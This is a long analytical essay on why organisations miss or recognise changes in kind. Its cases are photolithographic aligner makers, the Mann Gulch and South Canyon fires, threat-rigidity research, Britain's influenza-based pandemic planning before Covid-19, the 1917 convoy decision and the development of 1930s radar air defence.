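Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. They interviewed more than a hundred people and collected cost and sales data for every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. The basic technology hardly changed in that time, but the connections between the parts changed four times, and each time the leading company lost its lead.

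| Generation of machine | Leading company and its share of sales | A leader from the generation before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares are based on all sales up to 1986, when companies were still selling every type, so the figures for the newest machines are provisional.

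Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In these machines the mask touches the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them, and Kasper was the first to offer this as an option. It reused the mechanism that had briefly separated mask and wafer in its old machines. The mechanism's precision had hardly mattered in those machines, but in the new one the whole image depended on how precise the mechanism was and how it fitted with the other parts.

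Customers complained that Kasper's proximity aligner produced inaccurate images. Kasper blamed errors in how the customers processed their wafers, which had been the usual cause with contact aligners, and spent little time on the aligner's mechanism. When Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism, Kasper's engineers examined it and called it a copy of their own. They had used the checklist for contact aligners, on which the mechanism was not important. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA later called Nikon's stepper a copy of its own machine.

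The move from contact to proximity aligners was a change in kind for Kasper's engineers. Between 1968 and 1973 they had reduced the smallest feature their contact aligners could print from fifteen microns to five, but more progress of that sort would not have given them the steady gap between mask and wafer that a proximity aligner needs.

The study has weaknesses. Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect, so they partly selected the case by its outcome. They interviewed people in 1987 and 1988 about decisions made up to 25 years earlier, so hindsight may have biased the answers. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and changed its top managers several times, which may have contributed to its decline. Still, the industry's leader lost its place four times in a row, which is hard to attribute to one company's bad management.

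"Architectural Innovation" suggested that the idea might apply beyond product design, and it fits the hijackings of 2001 rather well. The hijackers used airliners, passengers and threats of violence, as earlier hijackers had. Their main change was who flew the aircraft. The FAA's controllers had learned to listen for a code from the pilot and to treat silence as a fault, much as Kasper had learned to treat a bad image as a processing error.

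### The fire at Mann Gulch

A crew of firefighters in Montana had only minutes to notice their mistake, compared with Kasper's years. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, the organisational theorist Karl Weick (1993) reanalysed their story, which Norman Maclean had told in his book *Young Men and Fire*.

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who arrive by parachute) landed near a small fire in Mann Gulch. A ranger who had been fighting it alone joined them. They and the spotters on the aircraft expected a "10:00 fire", one that the crew could surround and control by ten the next morning.

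The fire soon stopped behaving as the crew expected, but each sign of this came with some reassurance. The flames across the gulch looked intense, yet one of the men was taking photographs. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, had said the forest near the landing place could be a death trap, but then stopped to eat.

At 5:40 p.m. Dodge was leading the crew down towards the river when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was only 200 yards ahead. He turned the men round and led them up a steep, grassy slope. The flames behind them were thirty feet high and moving at about seven miles an hour. He shouted at the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in the grass ahead of them and told them to lie down in the ashes, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn.

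None of the crew followed their foreman, Dodge, onto the ground he had burned. He seemed to them to be setting fire to their only way out, and one man thought he had gone mad. They ran for the top of the ridge. Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey got through a gap in the rocks unhurt. Dodge survived in the ashes, and the other thirteen died.

The crew usually responded to a fire by clearing a strip around it. Once the fire was racing through grass towards them, another dozen men with shovels would only have put more people in danger. The threat had therefore changed in kind for the crew, but in degree for the Forest Service, because 450 men brought the fire under control over the next five days.

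Weick argues that the crew lost their understanding of the fire and their organisation at the same time. The men hardly knew one another, and the line had stretched out. Dodge had been away scouting, and his deputy had been leading the crew instead of walking at the back, where he normally checked that everyone had understood the orders. When Dodge gave a strange order, the men had no particular reason to trust it and no time to discuss it.

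Much of this is an interpretation of what the thirteen men who died were thinking. Maclean began collecting documents 27 years after the fire, when Dodge was also dead. An official had persuaded the other two survivors to change their testimony about the timing of events. The official time of death, 5:56, comes from a watch whose hands had melted, but another recovered watch read 5:42.

Simpler explanations could account for much of the men's behaviour. The fire was deafening, so some of them may not have heard the order. They also had no training in lighting an escape fire. Running uphill was the obvious thing to do, and it saved two people. Weick's account is most convincing for the period before they ran, when the men had time to ask questions but saw little reason to because they believed it was a 10:00 fire.

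### Why firefighters keep their tools

Forty-five years later, fourteen firefighters died in the South Canyon fire in Colorado. Some of them also kept hold of heavy equipment as they ran, even after others shouted at them to drop it. Investigators found one of the dead still holding the handle of a saw. Weick's *South Canyon Revisited* cites an estimate that the firefighters could have moved 15 to 20% faster without their packs and tools.

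*Drop your tools* (Weick, 1996) lists ten possible reasons why firefighters keep their tools when fleeing a fire, ranging from not hearing the order to drop them to not trusting the person who gives it. Several are practical. Firefighters train with tools in their hands and never practise throwing them away. Instructors tell smokejumpers early and often to carry out all the equipment that was dropped to them, because it is expensive. Quentin Rhoades, a survivor of the South Canyon fire, ran about 300 yards uphill before he noticed the saw on his shoulder, then lost more time looking for a spot where it wouldn't burn.

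A firefighter who drops the tools then has to do something else, and it may be unclear what. At South Canyon, some people shouted to run for the ridge while others stopped to unfold their fire shelters, small tents that reflect heat. Nobody can do both well, and carrying on with the tools puts off the choice.

Firefighters also keep their tools because of what the tools mean to them. Dropping them means admitting failure, in a job where people pride themselves on coping. One firefighter said that putting down a saw was like running up a white flag. Weick thinks the tools are also part of a firefighter's identity, and that without them firefighters are just people in danger.

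People in a line also mislead each other. If the leader keeps his tools, the second person concludes that he isn't frightened and keeps hers, and so on down the line. Everyone may be afraid while believing the others are calm. The last person feels the most heat, but the people ahead aren't looking back.

Weick offers these as possibilities and doesn't say how much each contributed. The practical reasons alone could explain most of what happened, and they are easier to fix. He suggests that trainers tell people plainly that they will want to hang on to their equipment and that doing so could kill them.

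### Threat rigidity

The best-known theory of behaviour under such pressure comes from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argue that when something threatens the vital interests of a person, group or organisation, attention narrows, people rely on fewer sources of information, and control passes to fewer, more senior people. These changes lead the group to fall back on the response it has practised most.

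A group that stops debating carries out its practised response faster. This can help when the threat is close to one the group has met before, because the practised response may be exactly right. If the threat has changed in kind, the group does the wrong thing faster and takes in less of the evidence that it is wrong, so the theory implies that the harm is greatest in these cases.

The prediction also depends on where people think the threat comes from and whether they expect to overcome it. Staw and colleagues predict that people who blame an outside cause and expect to win will rally round their leaders and ignore dissenters. If people blame their own failings, or expect to lose, the group should become less cohesive, its leaders weaker and disagreement more open.

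Mann Gulch fits the second version better. The men did fall back on running, which everyone has practised, but the foreman lost control altogether instead of gaining more. The theory is hard to refute because either tighter or looser control can count in its favour unless someone has measured beforehand what the group expected. On 11 September, the FAA's command centre said that people much higher up had to decide about fighters, but the procedures had always required this, so it does not show that control moved upwards.

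The original evidence was also indirect, because Staw and colleagues were reviewing other people's research. Much of their evidence on individuals came from stress experiments of the 1940s and 1950s, and they admitted that "threat" and "control" did not mean quite the same thing across the literatures. A person under stress in a laboratory and a ministry facing a budget crisis may both become rigid for unrelated reasons.

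More than forty years of further work has not settled this. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) in the *Journal of Management*, found that the theory was popular but that researchers had often departed from its assumptions and core arguments. The reviewers call for studies to establish which threats produce rigidity, under what conditions, and how the effects develop over time and between levels of an organisation. Until researchers answer these basic questions, threat rigidity is a reasonable warning about what may happen in an organisation, but a weak basis for predicting what a particular one will do.

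A later fire suggests that people can also fail by reinterpreting too often. Nineteen firefighters died at Yarnell Hill in Arizona in 2013 after leaving burned ground, where they were safe, for a ranch they also thought was safe. In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway argue that the fire kept changing the weather around it, so the crew had to start reassessing the situation before they had finished their last assessment. They had hardly any time to become attached to a wrong interpretation. If this is right, telling them to keep questioning their assumptions would not have helped much.

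### When a threat brings money, risk and search

However, some evidence suggests that people who face a loss become bolder, which is not what one would expect if threat simply made them cling to what is familiar. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble is worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92% chose it. When people were offered the same amounts as gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

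Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that a company looks for new solutions when its results disappoint, and that it usually starts near the problem and near what it already does.

The Federal Reserve did something similar in 2008 when, under great pressure, it began lending to investment banks, which normally could not borrow from it. One study of the period is titled *Economists in the 2008 Financial Crisis: Slow to See, Fast to Act*. The new loans were bold, but they still applied a central bank's oldest remedy to a new group of borrowers.

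Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of how newspapers responded to the internet helps reconcile these findings. Gilbert distinguished between *resource rigidity*, where an organisation won't pay for anything new, and *routine rigidity*, where it pays but keeps working as before. A strong sense of threat reduced the first and increased the second. Newspaper managers who feared for their print business funded websites, but the same fear led them to tighten control and experiment less, and they tended to run the site like a print newspaper.

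Gilbert closely studied a small number of companies in one industry, so the finding needs testing elsewhere. But it agrees with Henderson and Clark, who found that in nearly every case the established company invested heavily in the next generation of aligners and still had little success. It is also compatible with Kahneman and Tversky's result. Their subjects took a bigger risk, but they were choosing between two options the experimenters had written and didn't have to think of a third.

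If Gilbert is right, a rising budget is poor evidence that an organisation has recognised a change in kind. A change in anyone's job or reporting line since the threat appeared would be better evidence.

Dodge is the hardest case for threat rigidity to explain. With less than two minutes to spare, he came up with a response that nobody had taught him. Weick writes that, from what psychologists know about stress, this should not have happened. James Fenimore Cooper had described escape fires on the prairie in an 1827 novel, but there is no sign that Dodge had read it, and most of his experience was in forests, where the method doesn't work. He did know that a fire needs fuel, and he had been in the Forest Service longer than anyone else on the crew at Mann Gulch. His experience did not stop him from finding a new way to survive, though newcomers may still find it easier to question an old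 picture, as Heuer thought.

### When routines are right

Henderson and Clark accepted that companies need routines. An engineer who reconsidered every possible design for each new fan would never finish one, and the habits that ruined Kasper had earlier made it as good as any company in its market. The belief in 10:00 fires also came from experience. Smokejumpers are sent to put out fires while they are small, and they usually succeed. But as Weick points out, a crew that always succeeds learns very little about large fires.

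People who abandon a working method too early also lose. For years engineers expected X-rays or beams of electrons to replace ordinary light in printing circuits. By 1990 those alternatives were still mostly in laboratories, while companies using light had shrunk the features they printed from fifteen to twenty microns to less than half a micron. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, called this the "unexpectedly long old age" of the technology. The companies that kept using light were right to do so, though many of them failed to notice when the machines that used it had changed.

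Firefighters usually have good reason to keep their tools. A crew that threw them away whenever a fire behaved unusually would lose a lot of equipment and put out fewer fires. Firefighters may even need a tool to survive, since they have to scrape the ground clear before they lie down under a fire shelter.

If people under pressure do what they have practised most, it makes more sense to have them practise a second response, and learn the signs that it is needed, than to train them to distrust their routines in general. The Forest Service did this after Mann Gulch by adding the escape fire to firefighters' training, so a firefighter who sees a foreman light the grass today can recognise what he is doing.

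## Planning for a single scenario: Britain's influenza plan and Covid-19

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was one of the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. British officials had rehearsed for one many times, but most of the large exercises used influenza. When Covid-19 arrived, the country's only pandemic strategy was for influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

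### One scenario for each kind of danger

A *reasonable worst-case scenario* describes how badly an emergency could plausibly go. Before the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat kept a confidential list of dangers to the country, grouped similar ones, and wrote one scenario for each group. National and local planners then worked out what they would need to cope with each scenario. This saved a great deal of work, but the plans would suit the other dangers in a group only if the scenario represented them well.

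Infectious diseases had two scenarios. The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) explains that officials derived the one for influenza from the influenza pandemics and seasonal outbreaks of the twentieth century. Up to half the population would have symptoms, in one or more waves lasting 15 weeks, and up to 2.5% of those people would die. For the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020, that gives

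67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The other scenario covered every other new infectious disease. Officials based it on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, none of them in Britain. The figures below are from successive risk assessments and appear in Hallett's report.

| Year | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
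| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. It was a new disease, not a form of influenza, and by June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving it had passed 225,000.

The figure of 200 deaths was much less certain than it looked. In 2013 an expert committee had advised the department that another outbreak like SARS was likely, but that nobody could yet say more about its probability or impact. The department still based the figure on the size of the last outbreak.

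### Coping with deaths

The influenza scenario described a pandemic that nobody had tried to slow down. Officials left out the effect of countermeasures because that effect would depend on the virus. This is a reasonable way to describe a danger, but planners then treated the scenario's outcome as more or less inevitable. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had warned that people might read a worst case as a prediction.

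A government planning paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) told departments to be ready for a pandemic in which 20% to 40% of workers might be absent at the peak, about 1.2 million people might need hospital care, and up to 750,000 might die outside hospital. The 2011 strategy set a lower figure for local planners, who should aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks. Perhaps half of these would come in the worst three weeks, or 35,000 to 52,500 a week. Officials repeated the lower figure in the 2016 risk assessment (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). Local planners would need help from national government if deaths came close to 750,000.

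The strategy's premise was that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus abroad or on arrival in Britain, and that planners could not count on local measures to gain time. The government would advise people to wash their hands and stay at home if ill, and encourage everyone else to carry on as normal. It would compel people by law only as a last resort.

Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Britain's pandemic strategy was "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic", and that Britain had needed one to prevent that effect. He had inherited the strategy and been responsible for it for about 18 months before Covid-19 arrived, so he had an obvious reason to blame it. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said he "half" agreed.

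### What this meant for tests, tracing and borders

*Contact tracing* means finding the people an infected person has met, so that they can isolate or take a test. In the 2019 scenario for a new disease, officials assumed that basic tracing would control an outbreak of only 2,000 patients. The influenza scenario had more than 30 million patients, and officials assumed that the virus would spread whatever they did. So neither scenario gave anyone a reason to build testing and tracing for a whole country. England also had only eight beds in its new centres for treating dangerous airborne diseases.

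The exercises had the same gap. Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved more than 950 people over three days and simulated an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. It began in the seventh week of the outbreak, after the decisions about borders and the first cases would have been made.

Exercise Alice, held that February, came much closer to what was needed. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. The outbreak grew from three patients to 50, with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled MERS in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed putting people in hotels and whether isolation should be compulsory. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

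Nobody allocated the actions. The department partly completed some of them, but it never produced the paper on South Korea or planned for quarantine. In September 2020 it acknowledged that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

The virologist Philip Mortimer had given similar advice in 2003. He wrote that Britain needed local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, and that quick fixes during each new emergency would not provide them. Officials had stockpiled vaccines and protective equipment, but the 2009 swine flu pandemic was so mild that many of these stocks went unused, so it was a poor test of whether they were adequate. Hospitals could use the protective equipment against any respiratory virus, but influenza vaccine would not work against a coronavirus.

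### Whether Covid-19 was a change in kind

Covid-19 looks like a change in kind for this plan if the test is whether a larger version of the plan would have worked. More hospital beds would have saved some lives, but neither they nor more mortuary space would have done much to slow the virus.

Covid-19 was probably no deadlier than the pandemic Britain had planned for. Hallett's report puts the share of infected people who died at 0.67% to 1.18%. At that rate, the virus would have killed roughly 225,000 to 395,000 people if half the population had caught it, and about 400,000 to 710,000 if 90% had. Both ranges are below the 837,500 deaths in the influenza scenario, though overwhelmed hospitals would have pushed them up.

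The change was in how much harm the government would accept. On paper, officials had been preparing to manage hundreds of thousands of deaths, but when ministers faced that prospect in March 2020, they ordered people to stay at home. No amount of the old response could have kept deaths within this lower limit. The same would have been true in a severe influenza pandemic, unless ministers had tolerated far more deaths from influenza than from a coronavirus, which seems unlikely. So the plan had probably been inadequate for its own scenario since 2011, and the mildness of swine flu had hidden this.

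For the response planned for the smaller scenario, however, Covid-19 was arguably a very large change in degree rather than in kind. Tracing and isolation do reduce infections, and a much larger version might have contained Covid-19 for a time, as it seems to have done in parts of East Asia. Hallett argues that if officials had considered the two kinds of outbreak together, they could have had a tracing system ready to expand. Tracing would have been harder than in 2003, because many people with Covid-19, unlike those with SARS, had no symptoms.

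### The wrong virus and the wrong assumption

Planners wrongly expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and they wrongly assumed that no one could slow its spread. Hancock thought the second mistake was much more serious. One way to test his view is to imagine correcting each mistake separately.

If officials had planned for a coronavirus pandemic but still assumed that it would inevitably spread, they might have bought more suitable supplies, but they would still have been preparing for mass deaths. If they had planned to slow an influenza pandemic, they would have needed laboratories, contact tracers, border rules and support for people in isolation, most of which would have been useful in 2020 with a different test. Hancock therefore seems to be right, whatever his motives.

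The mistakes were connected, though. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency, then responsible for public health in England, recorded that other countries had controlled SARS by tracing and quarantine, even without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. If officials had planned for a large coronavirus outbreak, they would have had good reason to study those countries. Influenza was the only disease for which they planned at that scale, so they had less reason to question whether spread was inevitable.

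People had raised both problems before the pandemic, so these criticisms are not only hindsight. An exercise in Northern Ireland in December 2003 identified a need for more discussion of how to prevent a virus's initial spread. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment inconsistently when making decisions about prevention. He repeated the point twice in 2014 and later told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2018 the World Health Organization's list of research priorities included coronaviruses and "Disease X", its name for an unknown disease that might cause the next pandemic.

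George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for a months-long lockdown of a whole population. He thought nobody had considered it possible until China did it in 2020.

### South Korea and Taiwan

After a serious outbreak of MERS in its hospitals in 2015, South Korea added spare isolation beds, some in rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and organised public and private laboratories into a network that could expand testing quickly. It detected its first cases of Covid-19 in January 2020 and was soon finding and isolating people who might be infectious.

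Taiwan had learned from SARS. In 2020 it expanded testing fast enough to identify, within a few days, people who might have been exposed, and it required them to quarantine. It also restricted international travel early. According to Hallett, these measures limited the spread of the virus.

Her account of both countries relies on a witness statement by Hunt, a politician, not an epidemiologist. It also can't separate the effect of the new systems from other differences. People who remembered SARS or MERS may have been more willing to wear masks and avoid crowds whatever their government did, and Taiwan is an island. But Britain is mostly an island too, and its officials had the 2005 report on SARS and the discussion at Exercise Alice. They lacked direct experience of a bad outbreak. Britain had only a handful of SARS cases, and officials had learned from its own recent pandemic, swine flu,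 that pandemics could be mild.

### The case for the planners

Influenza was the most likely cause of a pandemic, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, and the scenario had 750,000 deaths, which gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year. The other scenario would cause 200 deaths a year even if it happened every year. Given those figures, it made sense to concentrate on influenza.

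The weak point was the estimate of 200 deaths. If officials had also considered a coronavirus pandemic as deadly as the influenza one but only a tenth as likely, its expected toll would have averaged 2,250 deaths a year. Influenza would still have been the main priority, but a coronavirus would have justified some separate preparation.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the secretariat did not have the staff to write several scenarios for each danger. She said that planning for everything would have been unreasonable and that the aim was to build capabilities people could adapt. The 2011 strategy likewise said that its plans should be flexible enough for outbreaks such as SARS. Hallett praises the strategy's objectives, which included limiting the damage to society and the economy. Whitty thought it sensible to have a practical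 plan for when everything else fails, and much of the strategy was a plan of that kind.

Suppression, which means cutting infections hard enough to make an epidemic shrink, was also extremely expensive. British output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and one estimate puts the government's total spending on Covid-19 at more than £376 billion. Children missed school, and loneliness and exposure to violence at home increased. The 2011 strategy did not mention suppression at all, so its drafters did not weigh these harms against the lives that suppression might save. If they had, rejecting lockdowns might have been a defensible judgement.

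The inquiry's November 2025 report on political decision-making complicates the argument about cost. The inquiry judged that governments had done "too little, too late", and that earlier, milder measures might have made the first lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It also cited modelling which estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That number depends on the model's assumptions, but the argument about timing is plausible. Ministers who have to invent a response during an emergency will usually act later than those who have one ready.

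### Groupthink and unfinished work

Hallett found that advice to ministers often suffered from *groupthink*, the tendency of a close group to settle on a view and stop testing it. Advisers had too little freedom to dissent, and ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did too little to challenge it. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer for most of the 2010s, could not recall any debate about including other kinds of pandemic in the 2011 strategy. Hunt could not recall anyone telling him that the strategy needed updating. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", meaning a minor update.

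Groupthink is a good explanation for why a debate never happened. It is a weaker explanation for why Walport's repeated warnings changed so little, or why nobody wrote the paper on South Korea, because in those cases people had spoken up and the failure came afterwards.

Hallett recommends that governments regularly use red teams from outside the civil service to challenge their plans. Outsiders should be less likely to repeat the existing view, which the Israeli army's red teams did in September 2023. But even if a red team had criticised the influenza strategy well, officials could still have failed to act on its report. Her recommendations on exercises address this risk more directly. She wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months of each exercise and a published action plan within six.

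She also recommends that officials stop relying on single worst cases and assess a range of scenarios, including what they could do to prevent each one. Several scientists who had advised the government agreed. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that it would be impossible to have a separate plan for every virus, but that some general capabilities would be useful in any pandemic.

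### What the government had done by late 2026

The UK government added more general pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment in 2022. Its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026), published in March, finally replaced the 2011 strategy. In the part that covers England, the government promises plans for five main routes of transmission, including by insects and through food and water. By 2030 it wants contact tracing that can expand quickly and testing that can reach the whole population if necessary. It is also working on health measures at the border and has set aside about £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period.

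Britain lacked these capabilities in 2020, and most of them have so far only been promised. The Faculty of Public Health's *FPH Policy Response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy (2026)* (2026) calls the strategy "meaningful progress" but says that several areas need strengthening. Hallett wanted to stop having a single department lead preparations for emergencies on this scale, but the government kept that arrangement. The health department still leads, although the Cabinet Office now does more to coordinate the other departments.

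Exercise Pegasus should provide the best evidence so far about whether the new approach works. The Welsh Government describes it as the largest non-military exercise ever held in the UK. Its early findings included a need for clearer decision-making roles, particularly for local organisations. The full report is due in winter 2026.

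## When institutions recognise a shift, and when they see one that is not there

Officials sometimes replace a failing response in time. The Royal Navy did so in 1917, during the First World War, and Britain's air defence planners did so in the 1930s, before the Second. American health officials acted just as decisively in 1976 against an influenza pandemic that did not occur.

### The Royal Navy and the convoy

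In February 1917 Germany ordered its submarines, the U-boats, to sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. The Royal Navy responded mostly by patrolling the shipping routes and hunting for U-boats, with little success. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Germany lost 11 U-boats in the first four months of the year, when it was building seven or eight a month. In April alone the U-boats sank 226 Allied ships of over 500 tons. The National Interest's *School of Hard Knocks* puts the shipping lost that month at more than 874,000 tons. About one in four ocean-going ships that left Britain around then did not come back.

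The alternative was the convoy, a group of merchant ships escorted by warships. Navies had used convoys for centuries, but the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, advised against them. Its officers thought that a group of ships was a bigger target, that merchant captains could not keep formation, and that the navy had too few destroyers to escort everyone.

The first objection does not account for how empty the sea is. Suppose a U-boat can spot a ship ten miles away. A single ship is then visible across a strip of sea 20 miles wide, and for twenty ships sailing separately, the strips total 400 miles. If the twenty form a convoy two miles across, the strip is only 22 miles wide, so a U-boat has roughly one eighteenth as many chances to find them. When it does find them, it can usually fire at only one or two ships before the escorts reach it.

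The objection about destroyers depended on how many ships needed protection. The Admiralty published weekly figures showing about 2,500 arrivals at British ports and as many departures, partly to reassure neutral countries that trade was continuing. The count included small coastal vessels, and a ship that called at several ports appeared several times. Commander Reginald Henderson of the Admiralty's anti-submarine staff checked with the Ministry of Shipping and found that only about 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week.

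If each convoy of 20 ships needs six escorts for a week, 2,500 weekly arrivals would require 750 escorts, but 140 would require only 42. The published figures also made the losses look bearable. Thirty ocean-going ships sunk in a week would be 0.6% of 5,000 movements, but more than 10% of the 280 ocean-going voyages.

The navy already had evidence that convoys worked. Since February it had been escorting groups of colliers across the Channel to France, and U-boats had sunk only about two ships in every thousand. In late April the head of the anti-submarine division recommended a trial on the ocean routes, and the First Sea Lord, Sir John Jellicoe, approved it. The first trial convoy left Gibraltar on 10 May and reached Britain without losing a ship.

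The navy extended the convoy system gradually. In a message that August, the British Admiralty said that only about two ships a day were still arriving alone from the Atlantic, and that it now planned to form convoys for outward-bound ships too. The destroyers would escort one group out through the danger zone and then meet another coming home. U-boats had begun to concentrate on outward-bound ships, which is further evidence that convoys were protecting the homeward-bound ones.

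Worldwide losses fell to 87 ships in September. According to *British Shipping Records*, a newspaper summary of the War Cabinet's report on 1917, over 90% of Atlantic shipping now sailed in convoy and only 0.58% of convoyed ships had been lost. The navy had 3,400 minesweepers and patrol craft by then, so patrols may have contributed to the fall. But patrols had not stopped the losses in the spring, and more of them seem unlikely to have done so. The U-boat was probably a change in kind for the patrols, although the remedy, sailing in convoy, was a practice older than the steamship.

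Breemer (2010), in *Defeating the U-boat*, attributes the delay to the navy's professional culture, and sees it as a sign of how far such a culture can block change even when a country's survival is at risk. The navy's defenders reply that it was short of destroyers until the United States entered the war on 6 April. The shortage explains some of the delay, but not why nobody checked the number of ships earlier.

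### Air defence against the bomber

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and the leading Conservative in the government, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Most of the Royal Air Force's leaders agreed and wanted to deter an attack by building bombers.

They had a reasonable case. Britain listened for approaching aircraft with large concrete sound mirrors, which might pick up an engine 15 miles away. A bomber flying at 200 miles per hour covers that distance in four and a half minutes, less time than a fighter needed to climb to the bomber's height, so the defenders would have had to keep fighters in the air all day. As bombers got faster, the warning became shorter, and building more mirrors would not have lengthened it much.

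In June 1934 A. P. Rowe, a junior scientist at the Air Ministry, read its files on air defence and found very little science in them. He warned that Britain was likely to lose a war within ten years unless scientists found some new way to help. His superior, Harry Wimperis, persuaded the ministry to set up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard, which first met in January 1935.

Wimperis had also asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio scientist, whether a beam of radio waves could disable an aircraft. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it couldn't, but that an aircraft might reflect enough radio energy to reveal where it was. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was responsible for the air force's research, wanted a demonstration before funding anything. On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt and Wilkins detected a bomber about eight miles away using a BBC transmitter at Daventry.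 Dowding backed the work, and by the spring of 1936 the detection range was about 75 miles, a distance that a bomber flying at 250 miles per hour takes 18 minutes to cover.

Fighter pilots still needed someone to turn radar readings into directions. Tizard arranged trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, in which controllers practised guiding fighters towards bombers before the radar stations were ready. They could build on a network of observers, telephone lines and plotting rooms that dated from the German raids of the First World War.

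The physicist Frederick Lindemann, a friend of Winston Churchill's, joined Tizard's committee but pressed for other ideas, including mines dropped by parachute in front of bombers. Two members resigned in protest at his conduct, and the air minister re-formed the committee without him. The Air Staff continued to favour bombers, but in December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, persuaded the Cabinet to give fighters priority, partly because they were cheaper.

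In the summer of 1940, the system let Fighter Command meet German daylight raids without exhausting itself on patrols. It could do little at night that winter, because its radar could not guide a pilot close enough to see a bomber in the dark. By May 1941, German raids had killed more than 40,000 civilians. Baldwin was therefore partly right, but, as Brodie later pointed out, a defence against ordinary bombs can succeed without stopping every bomber.

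### Two theories of how armed forces change

The political scientist Barry Posen argued in 1984 that armed forces seldom change unless someone makes them, because officers like routines they understand. In his account, civilian leaders who fear defeat have to intervene, usually with help from military "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who will work with them. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* contrasts this with the theory of Stephen Rosen, who attributed change to competition within each service.

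Stephen Rosen argues that peacetime military innovation comes from respected senior officers with a new theory of how the next war will be won. They need younger officers to develop the theory, but young officers avoid work that could ruin their careers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's New Ways of War* (2014) explains that the senior officers therefore create a new route to promotion, and that the change takes about a generation. A review on the publisher's page for Rosen's book says that, in his account, innovation owes little to civilian leaders or to better intelligence about enemies. If that is correct, an armed force can recognise a new threat and still not change, or change for reasons that have little to do with the threat.

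The convoy case seems to support Posen, though the timing complicates it. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, pressed for convoys, and Henderson went behind his superiors' backs to give him the real shipping figures, as one of Posen's mavericks would. But Jellicoe approved the convoy trial on 27 April, three days before the visit to the Admiralty at which Lloyd George later claimed to have imposed convoys. Jellicoe knew the visit was coming, which may have hurried him. Weapons and Warfare says no one person deserves sole credit, and mentions Captain Herbert Richmond as another officer who risked his career for the idea.

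Rosen's theory of promotion can't explain a change that took a few weeks. Henderson's recount does fit his separate account of wartime very well, in which a service learns only if it finds a better measure of whether it is winning. The promotion theory, which covers peacetime, may explain what happened afterwards. No group of senior officers had made a career out of protecting merchant ships, and the historian Stephen Roskill, quoted in Naval Submarine League's *Earlier Convoys*, found that the navy held no exercise in defending a slow convoy against submarines between 1919 and 1939. The navy had still remembered the decision to use convoys, and it started them promptly when war broke out in 1939.

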